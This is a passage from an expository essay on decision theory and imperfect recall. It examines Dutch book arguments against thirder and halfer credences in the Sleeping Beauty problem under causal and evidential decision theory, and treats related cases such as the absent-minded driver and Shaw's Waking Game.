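On waking, the EDT thirder has credence 2/3 in Tails and expects to win $20 on Tails and lose $35 on Heads, so she values the contract at 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 35, or about $1.67. A CDT thirder counts only $10 on Tails and expects to lose $5. Both kinds of EDT halfer expect to lose $7.50, and a CDT halfer expects to lose $12.50, so the EDT thirder is the only agent in the table who accepts.

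If the waking contract loses a on Heads and wins b at each Tails waking, and the Sunday contract wins s on Heads and loses t on Tails, the bookmaker needs

2b < t ≤ s < a ≤ 4b.

The amounts above are 20, 25, 26, 35 and 40. The room between 2b and 4b comes entirely from the double counting.

Briggs published the first Dutch book of this kind. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins her $15 on Heads and loses her $15 on Tails. At each waking, she is offered a contract that loses her $20 on Heads and wins her $5 on Tails. She is indifferent to the Sunday bet because the coin is fair. When she wakes, her credence in Heads is 1/3 and she counts the $5 win from both Tails wakings, so she is also indifferent to the contract (1/3 × $20 = 2/3 × $10). Adding a tiny bonus to each payoff makes her prefer to accept every bet, and she then loses almost $5 whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

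### Is the double counting a mistake?

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), an essay that supports combining EDT with thirding or single halfing, denies that Briggs's book reveals a fault. If Beauty can commit on Sunday to a plan for the whole experiment, she commits to taking only the Sunday bet, because accepting both bets guarantees a loss. If she can't commit, she decides about the waking bet when she wakes, and by then she thinks Tails likely enough to make it worthwhile. On this view, she has no reason to judge the bet from the standpoint of Sunday, which she no longer occupies.

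This defence resembles Schwarz's defence of the CDT halfer, who also loses money through choices that are each reasonable by her own standards. The defence makes the Dutch book harmless to her theory, but it would do the same for most Dutch books spread over time. Lewis's forecaster, for example, could also have avoided her loss by committing in advance to ignore her later credences. Anyone who relies on the defence therefore can't use such books against a rival position.

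The essay also discusses a case from Paul Christiano in which nobody's memory is erased. You give a mathematical statement a credence of 1/2, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that the statement is true. Christiano thinks you should now bet at 99:1 odds, but someone who follows EDT and cares about everyone's winnings may bet at much longer odds.

Suppose that 100 people share their winnings, reason alike and each use a calculator to check the same statement, and that exactly one of the calculators is wrong. If the statement is true, 99 people see "true", and if it is false, one person does. A thirder who sees "true" considers the statement 99 times as likely to be true as false. If she also follows EDT, she multiplies her possible winnings by 99, because 99 people, including her, would win. She would therefore risk up to $9,801 to win $1. As a policy for the group,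 the bet is worth taking only if each person who takes it risks at most $99.

The essay replies that the number of people, 99, is evidence about which world is actual and separately determines how much a decision to bet achieves in that world. It adds that there seems to be no principled objection to an agent who takes both into account. But the group still loses money if everyone risks $200 to win $1, and each member cares only about the group's total.

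### The criterion for an evidential decision theorist

We can adapt the proof of the criterion to EDT if we assume that a choice at one observation is evidence only about choices at the same observation. Let Q(w|i) be an agent's total credence in the histories in world w that have observation i. To evaluate a contract at i, she adds up its gains over all the histories in w with that observation and multiplies the sum by Q(w|i). In the bookmaker's requirements, the coefficient of b(c) for observation i is therefore Q(w(c)|i) instead of q(c|i).

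The unknowns now cancel when L(i) × Q(w|i) = m(w) for every world w in which i occurs. Summing over those worlds gives

Q(w|i) = m(w) / (sum of m over the worlds where i occurs)

whenever the denominator is positive. There is no Dutch book against the agent exactly when a single m satisfies this condition at every observation. As with the version for settlement weights, this is a short extension of the proof rather than a published theorem.

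The condition is ordinary conditionalization on the claim that i occurs somewhere in the world, which Briggs calls the Halfer Rule. How the agent divides a world's credence among its histories no longer matters. Beauty could have credence 1/2 in Heads and be certain that it is Monday without changing her waking bets, because EDT counts the bets at both Tails wakings whichever day she thinks it is.

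A waking credence of p in Heads requires a witness of 2p/(1 + p) for a causal decision theorist and p for an evidential decision theorist.

| Position, with EDT | m(Heads) required on Sunday | Required on waking | Required on a known Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Single halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under EDT, only the double halfer passes the Dutch book test. A bet offered once the agent knows it is Monday still exploits a single halfer, because it occurs once whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, so EDT values it as CDT does. The bookmaker can also avoid betting on Sunday by replacing the Sunday contract with one that loses her $14 on Heads and wins her $8 at each Tails waking, then offering the same Monday contract as before. With EDT, she expects to gain $1 from each contract but loses $3 in total. Under CDT, bets during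 the experiment could exploit her only when combined with a bet outside it.

Similarly, instead of making the $26 and $25 contract with an EDT thirder on Sunday, the bookmaker can wait until the thirder knows it is Monday. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 on both occasions, so she still accepts and loses the same amounts.

Briggs proves that CDT with thirding and EDT with the Halfer Rule are both safe from Dutch books. Both kinds of agent bet at what Briggs calls *thirder odds*. They multiply each world's probability by its number of wakings and by the bet's payoff there, and they accept the bet if these products add up to more than 0. A bookmaker who could exploit such an agent could also exploit an imaginary agent who bets once in each world, with stakes scaled by the number of wakings there, and Teller's theorem rules that out.

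Briggs finds the same pairing by measuring inaccuracy instead of money. The *Brier score* of a credence is the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. If Beauty has credence p in Heads at every waking and adds up her scores, her expected total is (1 − p)²/2 + 2p²/2, which is lowest when p is 1/3. If she averages the scores within each world, her expected average is (1 − p)²/2 + p²/2, which is lowest when p is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should use the total, which supports thirding, and evidential decision theorists should use the average, which supports halfing.

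On Briggs's view, what Beauty should believe about the coin depends on which decision theory is right. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers this an odd way to form beliefs. Someone unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT would, for that reason, also have to be unsure how to respond to evidence. Beauty's credence in Heads would also depend on how much she cares about other people, since the double counting disappears if she ignores their winnings.

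### Conitzer's book against EDT

Conitzer points out that Briggs's proof relies on the unstated assumption that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. His Dutch book against EDT uses a case in which her information differs between awakenings, and it works against both halfers and thirders.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells her a bet for $20 that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet for $24 that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite color to Monday's.

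| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday bet | no offer | +9 | +9 | no offer |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each sequence of rooms has probability 1/4, so the Sunday bet has an expected gain of $1. Three sequences include a white room, and each includes it once. When Beauty wakes in a white room, thirders and both kinds of halfer therefore give each of these three sequences a credence of 1/3.

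A causal decision theorist refuses the waking bet because its expected value is 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2. An evidential decision theorist notices that she would face the same problem in the black room, with the colors reversed. If she accepts now, she expects that she would accept there too. She then expects to win $18 in the two sequences with both rooms, so she values the bet at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. She accepts in either room and loses $2 overall.

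Conitzer explains the error as a kind of selection bias. From the white room, Beauty counts black-room bets only in sequences that also include a white room, and she wins all of those. She would lose a black-room bet if the sequence were black and then grey, but she can rule that sequence out because she sees white walls. Always accepting the bet actually loses $3 on average.

A thirder who follows CDT can also explain why EDT halfers seemed safe before. On her view, they count each act's effects too many times and fail to give a world extra credence for containing their present observation several times. These errors cancel if Beauty cannot distinguish her present situation from any other that resembles it. White and black rooms resemble each other but are easy to distinguish, so Beauty overcounts the effects of her choice without a compensating error in her credences.

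Conitzer's case closely resembles Michael Titelbaum's *Technicolor Beauty*, which adds a red or blue piece of paper to each waking of the original experiment, with a different color each time if Beauty wakes twice. In Titelbaum's version, being asleep on Tuesday replaces waking in the grey room. Under the Halfer Rule, Titelbaum's Beauty lowers her credence in Heads to 1/3 whichever color she sees, and some halfers reject that result. Conitzer has Beauty wake on both days so that the single halfer's rule also gives 1/3. A halfer could still object that grey-room wakings belong to a different reference class, but Conitzer finds it hard to see a reason to exclude them that doesn't depend on which bets the bookmaker offers.

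### How much correlation the book needs

Beauty avoids the loss if she treats her choice in a white room as no evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable unless Beauty has a special reason to think the colors matter. Similarly, someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will expect her to be kind to people on her right. A neurologist might tell Beauty that she uses separate parts of her brain for decisions in white and black rooms, and her choices could then be independent. But Conitzer can instead stipulate that the neurologist found no effect of color on her decisions, and his argument needs only one such case.

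The correlation needn't be perfect. Suppose that accepting in one room, compared with declining, raises Beauty's probability of accepting in the other by d. The waking bet is then worth

2/3 × 9 × (1 + d) − 1/3 × 24 = 6d − 2,

so she accepts whenever d is greater than 1/3. With other stakes, the bookmaker can use any positive d. If d is only 0.1, for example, he can offer a waking contract that loses $215 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins $100 otherwise. Beauty values it at (220 − 215)/3, or about $1.67. On Sunday, he offers her a contract that wins $210 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses $205 otherwise. She accepts everything and loses $5 in every case.

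Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss, in which two Beauties share a bank account. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have been in a white room, and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. If both wake, they wake at the same time in separate rooms. They cannot communicate, and each expects the other to reason as she does. The bookmaker splits the Sunday bet between them, and together they lose $2.

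He admits that a sure loss is less clearly a sign of irrationality in a group than in one person. Rational players can end up with an outcome that all of them dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But unlike the prisoners, who want different things, these two Beauties both want only to increase the balance of one account.

### The independence assumption

In a 2024 draft, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer address the white and black rooms case by stipulating that, in the version of EDT they study, choosing an act at one observation gives the agent no evidence about her choices at any other. Beauty's choice in the white room is then no evidence about her choice in the black room, so she refuses the bet.

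Tewolde and colleagues build the same assumption into their definition of an EDT equilibrium. At each information set, the player asks whether she would do better with another probability distribution over her acts, assuming that she would use it at every node in that set and keep her original strategy everywhere else. In a CDT equilibrium, she considers changing her act at the present node alone. The two concepts coincide in games where no path passes through the same information set twice, a condition that fails when Beauty wakes twice.

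With the independence assumption, the combinations fare as follows against a bookmaker who knows no more than Beauty.

| Credences | With CDT | With EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | Safe | Exploitable |
| Single halfer | Exploitable | Exploitable |
| Double halfer | Exploitable | Safe |

Oesterheld and Conitzer reach the same verdict on all four exploitable combinations, and find that EDT with double halfing is compatible with choosing an ex ante optimal policy. CDT with thirding is safe whether or not the agent's choices are correlated, because a causal decision theorist ignores what her choice indicates about other choices.

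According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the result for double halfers requires that an agent's choices match those of everyone in her exact epistemic situation and nobody else's, and that she value their payoffs as much as her own. The essay expresses doubt that real agents always meet these conditions. The white and black rooms show what happens if choices match across different situations. If choices don't match within the same situation, the double halfer gives Tails too little weight. Suppose that accepting at one Tails waking raises her probability of accepting at the other by d. She then accepts the original waking contract if x + (1 + d)y is at least 0. This agrees with the best policy only if d is 1, and at d = 0 she bets like a CDT halfer.

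Double halfing is therefore safe under EDT only if an agent's decisions are perfectly correlated when its observations are the same and uncorrelated when they differ. A computer program that makes a separate decision for each possible input, with no common procedure behind them, might meet both conditions, but a person who works out a general strategy and applies it in both rooms would not.

### A halfer's case against CDT

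*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (March 2026) accepts that a CDT halfer is vulnerable to Hitchcock's Dutch book, and gives three reasons for concluding that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem.

It argues that CDT normally applies when the facts that affect the outcome are already settled. If Beauty wakes on Tuesday, she has already made her Monday choice, but on Monday she hasn't yet made her Tuesday choice. Halfers and thirders both think it's more likely to be Monday when she wakes. A causal decision theorist can reply that the order of the choices doesn't matter as long as neither causally influences the other. The drug removes any influence that Monday's choice might have had on Tuesday's.

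Another objection is about Beauty's expectations once she works out that she will also accept on the other day. Accepting and declining are then both worth about −$5 to her when she wakes, unless the bookmaker adds a bonus of more than $3.33 to each side of the waking bet. According to the paper, a rational person would refuse to enter such a situation. She could withdraw from the experiment on Sunday, or demand that the researchers stop it when she first hears about the waking bet. But the book excludes these options. If she may only accept or decline, a CDT halfer still prefers to accept. Stopping the experiment on Monday would also change how often she wakes.

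The paper also includes a variant in which Tails leads to 100 wakings instead of two. According to the paper, Beauty is more likely to vary her choices over so many wakings, which should make the case more suitable for CDT. Yet a CDT halfer who accepts the bet each time loses far more than with two wakings, whereas an EDT halfer refuses it however many wakings there are.

The last two objections apply to CDT only when it is combined with halfing. A CDT thirder also refuses Hitchcock's waking bet, whether there are two Tails wakings or 100, and she doesn't need to leave the experiment. A halfer who wants to avoid the losses should not follow CDT, but the losses don't establish whether she should change her decision theory or her credences.

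Adopting EDT doesn't make the paper's own position, single halfing, safe from Dutch books either. The paper gives Beauty a credence of 2/3 in Heads when she learns that it is Monday, and it rejects double halfing because learning the date changes nothing about the coin. A bookmaker can therefore exploit her with a bet offered after she learns that it is Monday.

The paper accepts that Technicolor Beauty, who sees a red or blue sheet at each waking, has credence 1/3 in Heads given that she sees red and also 1/3 given that she sees blue. It denies that this supports thirding, since she sees both colors on Tails and the two pieces of evidence therefore overlap. But if Beauty bets on these credences and expects to choose alike for both colors, Conitzer's stakes work with Heads in place of grey. Her Sunday bet wins $22 on Heads and loses $20 on Tails. Her bet at each waking loses $24 on Heads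 and wins $9 on Tails. Since she wakes once on Heads and twice on Tails, she loses $2 overall either way. The paper also mentions a calculation that treats red and blue as equally likely and mutually exclusive from Beauty's point of view. Her credence in Heads then stays at 1/2 when she sees a color, and she refuses the waking bet, but she can still be exploited when she knows it is Monday.

### Choosing between the two safe combinations

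If the independence assumption holds, a CDT thirder and an EDT double halfer accept the same bets at each observation, so we can't tell from their bets which of them has the right credences.

One advantage of CDT with thirding is that it assumes little. Conitzer's proof that a thirder's choices are ex ante optimal in additive games doesn't depend on how her choices at different observations are correlated. By contrast, an EDT double halfer can lose money in an additive game if she sees that two different situations call for the same reasoning, as in the white and black rooms. Outside additive games, CDT thirders also have problems, and Korzukhin published a Dutch book against them in 2020.

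Thirding also fits better with the ordinary rules of probability, since a double halfer doesn't conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday. If she follows EDT, she avoids the Dutch book because her betting odds when she wakes differ from her credences.

Christiano's calculator example shows especially clearly how credences can differ from betting odds. At least one of the 100 people sees "true" whether the statement is true or false. If their experiences are indistinguishable when they see "true", a double halfer who sees it therefore keeps her credence in the statement at 1/2, even though her calculator is right 99% of the time. She still bets on the statement at 99 to 1, because she expects 99 people, including her, to win if it is true and only herself to lose if it is false.

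## When choices change which histories occur

In an additive game, a thirder who follows CDT always chooses an ex ante optimal policy. Conitzer's proof assumes that Beauty's acts do not affect how often she wakes or what she observes later, and that switching one act for another changes the total payoff by the same amount whatever she does at her other wakings. Many decisions violate at least one of these conditions. For example, a driver who takes the first exit from a highway never reaches the second, and accepting a bet twice may cost less than accepting it once.

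### Why the proof needs additivity

Conitzer chooses a default act for each waking and defines the contribution of any other act as the change in the total payoff when Beauty does it instead of the default. In an additive game, this change doesn't depend on her other acts, so the total payoff is the sum of the contributions plus a constant she can't affect. The ex ante value then splits into a separate sum for each observation, and a thirder maximizes each sum.

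If the payoff from one act depends on Beauty's other acts, the act does not contribute a fixed amount to her total. To evaluate it, she must first assume something about her other acts, and the best act under that assumption may not be part of the best policy. In James Shaw's Waking Game, for example, Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands Heads and four times, on Monday to Thursday, if it lands Tails. Each time, she presses Left or Right.

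| What she presses | Payoff on Heads | Payoff on Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | $400 | $100 |
| Always Right | $200 | $200 |
| Left on Monday, Right at least once later | – | $200 |
| Right on Monday, Left at least once later | – | $100 |

Always pressing Left is worth $250 on average, and always pressing Right is worth $200. On Tails, if Beauty would otherwise always press Left, switching to Right on Tuesday adds $100, but switching on Wednesday as well adds nothing more, so the game isn't additive.

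A thirder has credence 1/5 in each of the five possible wakings. If she expects to press Left at any other wakings, Right is worth $180 to her now and Left $160. If she expects to press Right at the others, Right is worth $200 and Left $180. She presses Right in either case and ends up with the worse policy. A halfer gives more weight to Heads and presses Left.

Shaw counts this against thirders. Conitzer disagrees, because a causal decision theorist makes the same kind of mistake in *Three Awakenings*, where there is no coin and nobody disputes what her credences should be.

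### The absent-minded driver

In Shaw's game, Beauty's acts change only her payoff, but in the best-known example of imperfect recall, the agent's acts also determine which histories he reaches. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to the many responses to their example.

To get home, a driver has to take the second of two highway exits. The exits look alike, and when he reaches the second, he won't remember passing the first. He can randomize, continuing with probability p at each exit.

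| What he does | Where he ends up | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first exit | A frightening road | 0 | 1 − p |
| Takes the second exit | Home | 4 | p(1 − p) |
| Takes neither | A motel | 1 | p² |

Before he sets off, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². It is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The three worlds correspond to the three places he may end up. His policy determines how likely each world is, so the counting measure also depends on his policy. He reaches the first exit in every world and the second with probability p, so he expects to see 1 + p exits. When he sees one, his credence that it is the first is 1/(1 + p). If p = 2/3, his credence is 3/5 for the first exit and 2/5 for the second.

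Suppose he follows CDT and assumes he will continue with probability 2/3 at any other exit. If he leaves the highway now, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, the rest of the journey is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and if he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

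Now suppose he thinks he can choose a new p for both exits. He keeps his credence of 3/5 in the first exit, because it describes how he got here. The new p is then worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. It is worth 1.8 there, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. He therefore wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two plausible principles conflict. One is that a person shouldn't change a plan without new information or new preferences, and the other is that he should maximize his expected payoff given what he now believes.

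Changing to 1/3 doesn't end the problem, because a driver who had planned to continue with probability 1/3 would have credence 3/4 in being at the first exit and would want to change to 1/2. The only policy such a driver never wants to change is p = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein call the time-consistent strategy. Its average payoff is only about 1.19.

### What the driver controls

Whether there is a paradox depends on what the driver thinks he is choosing when he sees an exit. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that he can choose only his present act. On this view, which is CDT's, he should keep to 2/3. Itzhak Gilboa reached the same answer by treating the driver as two agents with the same payoffs, each taking the other's behavior as given.

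Piccione and Rubinstein don't think this assumption is obviously right. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind at one exit as a single event if it would be a good reason to expect the same change at the other. They accept that each assumption removes the paradox but deny that the description of the game determines which one to make.

They also think that the paradox is strongest when the driver can't randomize. His best plan is then always to continue, which pays 1. But if he follows it, he sees two exits on every journey, so when he sees one, he has credence 1/2 that it is the first and 1/2 that it is the second. Leaving now is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he leaves. If he instead plans always to leave, he knows he is at the first exit. He would rather continue, because he expects to leave at the second exit and get home. Restricting him to his present act doesn't help, because a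 driver who follows CDT has no stable plan unless he can randomize.

### A different answer, and a Dutch book argument for it

The model that Silvia Milano uses for Sleeping Beauty suggests another answer. It divides each world's probability equally between two times, even if the driver is already on the frightening road at one of them. When he sees an exit, he rules out that possibility and rescales the rest. His credence that he is at the first exit is then 1/(1 + p), as it is under the counting measure.

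The difference is in how he chooses p. Suppose he picks the value with the highest expected payoff, conditional on seeing an exit and on having that p at both exits. The expected payoff is

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p),

which is highest when p is the square root of 7/3, minus 1, or about 0.53.

This formula is twice the ex ante value of the journey, 4p − 3p², divided by the expected number of exits he sees. It gives the average payoff per exit seen, so an EDT thirder counts a journey twice if he sees two exits on it. Over many journeys, he averages about 1.28 per journey with p = 0.53, compared with 1.33 with p = 2/3.

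A defender of 0.53 may answer with a Dutch book argument. The driver counts as safe if he reaches home or the motel. Before he sets off, a bookmaker offers him a bet on whether he will be safe, then offers a second bet on the same question each time he sees an exit. If he is safe, he sees two exits and takes the second bet twice. In this argument, a *Dutch strategy* is a pair of such bets that he accepts but that together lose him money whether or not he is safe.

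Suppose his credence in being safe is p before he sets off and q when he sees an exit. There is no Dutch strategy against him exactly when

q / (1 − q) = 2p / (1 − p).

This is Hitchcock's calculation for Sleeping Beauty, with "safe" in place of Tails. The counting measure gives q = 2p/(1 + p), which satisfies the equation for every p. For example, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 is safe with probability 2/3. When he sees an exit, his credence that he is safe is 4/5, so the odds double from 2:1 to 4:1, as the equation requires.

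The argument therefore supports the driver's credences, which fit both 2/3 and 0.53. It does count against some other ways of reaching 2/3. For instance, when a driver sees an exit, he might take all the probability he had given to already being on the frightening road and give it to being at the first exit on the way there. His credence in being safe would stay at p, and a bookmaker could exploit him.

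The definition of a Dutch strategy is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning that leads to 0.53. It assumes that the driver considers only the present bet when he sees an exit, because he doesn't control what he accepts at the other one. But he gets 0.53 by assuming that his choice of p applies at both exits. Suppose he has already set p to about 0.53 and the bets can't change it. If he assumes that his choice about a bet also applies at both exits, a bookmaker can exploit him.

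| | Safe | Frightening road | Driver's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he sets off | −25 | +30 | +0.99 |
| At each exit | +10 | −40 | +1.44 |
| Total | −5 | −10 | |

At an exit, the driver accepts the bet because he has credence 0.69 in being safe and expects to win 10 twice if he is. To avoid the loss, he would have to treat each bet as a separate choice but his driving as a single choice for both exits.

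### A sure loss that is stable

The driver who follows CDT does well with p = 2/3, but a very bad policy can be stable in the same way. Suppose there is no coin, and Beauty is certain to wake on both Monday and Tuesday but can't tell the wakings apart. Each time, she can accept or decline a contract, and her total payoff depends on how many times she accepts.

| Number of times she accepts | Total |
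|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −$2 |
| 2 | −$1 |

If Beauty always accepts, she is certain to lose $1, which she could avoid by always declining. But suppose she follows CDT and is sure that she accepts at the other waking. She then loses $1 if she accepts now and $2 if she declines, so she accepts. It doesn't matter how likely she thinks it is that today is Monday, because the payoffs are symmetric between the two days. Thirders and both kinds of halfer face the same choice, since there is only one world.

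Whether she loses depends on what she expects to do at the other waking. If she thinks she will accept there with probability p, accepting now is worth p − 2 and declining is worth −2p, so accepting is better only if p is greater than 2/3. An agent who expects to decline will therefore decline both times and lose nothing. CDT allows either policy, but an agent who follows it can't switch from accepting to declining, because she would have to change both acts together.

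Schwarz uses a similar comparison to defend the causal decision theorists in his game with a clone, who are certain to lose $5 each once a side bet is included. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he points out that if one player had refused to open her box while the other opened his, she would have faced an expected loss of $15. She is exploitable, but refusing wouldn't have been rational for her. Beauty can use the same defence here, but it is harder to accept because she is alone, the money is all hers, and she knows that declining twice would cost nothing.

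If Beauty accepts with probability p each time, the policy is worth

−p² − 2 × 2p(1 − p) = 3p² − 4p.

This is the driver's formula with its sign reversed, so the driver's best policy, p = 2/3, is now the worst, with an average loss of $1.33. The value rises from there in both directions, to 0 at p = 0 and −1 at p = 1. Both ends are *local maxima*, meaning that any small change from them makes the policy worse. At p = 1, for example, Beauty does better only by reducing p below 1/3.

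### Why the best policy is stable

A local maximum is enough for CDT because a causal decision theorist considers changing only one act at a time. This is also why the best policy is always compatible with CDT if the agent is a thirder and can randomize.

Suppose an agent already has the best policy. At some observation i, she considers raising the probability of act a by a small amount ε and lowering the probability of an act she sometimes performs by the same amount. The change applies at every history with that observation. The chance that it alters what she does at one of them is proportional to ε. The chance that it alters what she does at two is proportional to ε², which is negligible if ε is small enough. The value of her policy therefore changes by about

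ε × (sum over histories with observation i of the probability of reaching that history × the gain from switching acts there and nowhere else).

A thirder's credence in a history is the probability of reaching it divided by M(i), the expected number of times she has observation i. The sum in brackets is therefore M(i) times the gain that a CDT thirder expects from switching once. If she expected a positive gain, a small change would improve the policy, but the policy is already the best one, so she has no reason to switch.

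We can check this with the driver. If he is a CDT thirder who continues at each exit with probability p, he expects continuing to be worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving. Multiplying by 1 + p, the expected number of exits he reaches, gives 4 − 6p, which is the derivative of the ex ante value, 4p − 3p², with respect to p.

Other credences lack this property. A double halfer who plans to continue with probability 2/3 has credence 2/3 that he is at the first exit and 1/3 that he is at the second. Under CDT, leaving is worth 4/3 to him and continuing is worth 5/3, so he continues and abandons the best policy. The only probability of continuing that he has no reason to change is about 0.74, which has a slightly lower expected payoff than a probability of 2/3.

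Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit Piccione and Rubinstein with the result that every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT and thirding. This result doesn't require an additive game, but its conclusion is weaker than that of Conitzer's theorem, which guarantees that a CDT thirder chooses optimally in additive games. In other games, she could settle on an optimal policy, but worse policies may also be compatible with CDT and thirding.

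Tewolde and colleagues describe exactly which policies she could settle on. They are the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points* of the ex ante value, a standard idea in optimization. At such a point, no small permitted change raises the value at a positive rate. If the policy is a single probability p between 0 and 1, the value must have zero slope at p. If p is 0, the value must not start to rise as p increases, and if p is 1, it must not start to rise as p decreases.

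For Beauty's contract, the points are 0, 2/3 and 1. Although p = 2/3 is the worst policy, it qualifies because the value is flat there. If she expects to accept at the other waking with probability 2/3, accepting and declining now are both worth −$1.33, so she has no reason to change.

The two button games have a similar structure. Shaw's rules prohibit randomizing, but if we allow it, always pressing Left is no longer the best policy.

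| Game | Best policy | Average payoff | Another stable policy for a CDT thirder | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking Game | Right 9% of the time | $252.22 | Always Right | $200 |
| Three Awakenings | Right 15% of the time | $220.71 | Always Right | $100 |
| Contract offered twice | Never accept | $0 | Always accept | −$1 |

A thirder can therefore reply to Shaw that her credences are compatible with a better policy than always pressing Left. But CDT does not require her to choose that policy over always pressing Right.

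### Stable policies that aren't the best

A policy can be stable and still fail to be a local maximum. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, a player wins 5 by choosing L, then R, and then X. At the first two choices, which she can't tell apart, she may also choose C, after which she gets nothing whatever she does. Suppose her policy is to choose C and then X. If she switches to L just once, she chooses C at the next opportunity and still gets nothing. If she switches to R, she skips a stage and X pays nothing. A causal decision theorist therefore has no reason to change. But if her policy gave both L and R even a slight chance, she would sometimes win 5. If she chose L half the time and R half the time, she would win 1.25 on average.

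The driver can also get stuck with a worse policy if someone at each exit offers him 1.5 to end the journey there. Joseph Halpern and Adam Grove observed that the driver values the journey at 4/3 before he leaves but at more when he sees an exit, even though he was certain to see one. If he continues with probability 2/3, exiting and continuing are each worth 1.6 to him at an exit, so he refuses the offer every time and averages 4/3 per journey. If he always accepted, he would get 1.5 per journey. Always accepting is also stable, since a driver who expects to accept at the second exit gains nothing by continuing past the first.

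Bad policies can also be stable when no observation occurs twice in the same world. Battigalli (1997) describes an example in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*. A player can take a payoff of 3 immediately or enter a game of chance. If she enters, she learns whether a random move was "left" or "right" and can then stop with 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the random move and has to guess it. A correct guess pays 5 after "left" and 6 after "right", and a wrong guess pays nothing.

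Her best plan is to enter, stop after "left", go on after "right", and guess "right", which is worth 4 on average. The opposite plan, in which she goes on only after "left" and then guesses "left", is worth 3.5, but it is also stable. If she is following it and sees "right", going on would lead her to guess wrongly, so she stops.

Battigalli proves that every optimal plan passes a test he calls *constrained time consistency*, and he uses this example to show that some suboptimal plans pass it too. In his test, a player who reconsiders her plan may change her present act and what she would do at observations the original plan could never lead to. She must otherwise expect to follow the plan, because her later self will be unable to know that she has changed it.

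Piccione and Rubinstein think this is reasonable in some situations but not all. They imagine an officer who can see a battlefield but can't describe the enemy's position to his artillery. He may still be able to send the order to fire. Similarly, a player who will forget the random move might be able to remember what she decided to guess.

An agent could try to avoid the bad policies by finding all the stable ones and choosing the best, but Tewolde and colleagues show that this can be very hard to compute. Deciding whether any stable policy reaches a given average payoff is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as many problems that nobody has found a fast general method for. Finding just one stable policy is easier in one respect, because the agent can repeatedly make small changes that increase the ex ante value. But she may end up with a poor one, depending on where she starts. With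 Beauty's contract, anyone who starts with p above 2/3 ends up always accepting.

### Korzukhin's book against CDT thirders

CDT thirders can therefore suffer sure losses too. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs a Dutch book against them in a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. He combines it with earlier Dutch books to draw two conclusions.

Briggs had already constructed a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. Korzukhin argues that if a bookmaker can exploit thirders under either theory, we have a reason to be halfers that relies only on decision theory. Hitchcock had constructed a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT. Together with Korzukhin's book, this means that a bookmaker can exploit causal decision theorists whether they are thirders or halfers, which is a reason to reject CDT.

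Korzukhin's explanation is that CDT lets an agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible. Beauty, for example, can't accept her contract exactly once if she is certain to do the same thing at both wakings. Yet CDT tells her to accept only because accepting once would cost $2. An evidential decision theorist ignores that outcome, compares losing $1 with losing nothing, and declines.

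A causal decision theorist can reply that she can't choose without considering what would happen if she acted differently. Before she decides, she doesn't know that she will accept now, so she can't yet rule out accepting only at the other waking. The reply is less convincing if she is also certain that her two choices will match.

Conitzer's theorem limits what Korzukhin's Dutch book can show about credences. The theorem rules out a sure loss for any CDT thirder who knows the rules of an additive game, so a Dutch book against her must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. If the game is not additive because payoffs interact, a sure loss may have nothing to do with how she divides her credence. For example, Beauty's contract exploits every causal decision theorist who expects to accept it, including those who are certain what day it is.

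A thirder can also reply that her credences and decision theory don't force her to lose. If she can decline every bet and can randomize, the best policy doesn't guarantee a loss, and it is compatible with both CDT and thirding. But this only partly answers Korzukhin, because a theory of rational choice that permits a certain and avoidable loss still seems incomplete.

His argument for halfing also requires some version of halfing to withstand the same test. But under EDT, a bookmaker can exploit single halfers, as well as double halfers who expect to make matching choices in similar situations. If we allow every kind of game and every kind of correlation, a bookmaker can exploit all of the positions.

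### Changing the credences to suit CDT

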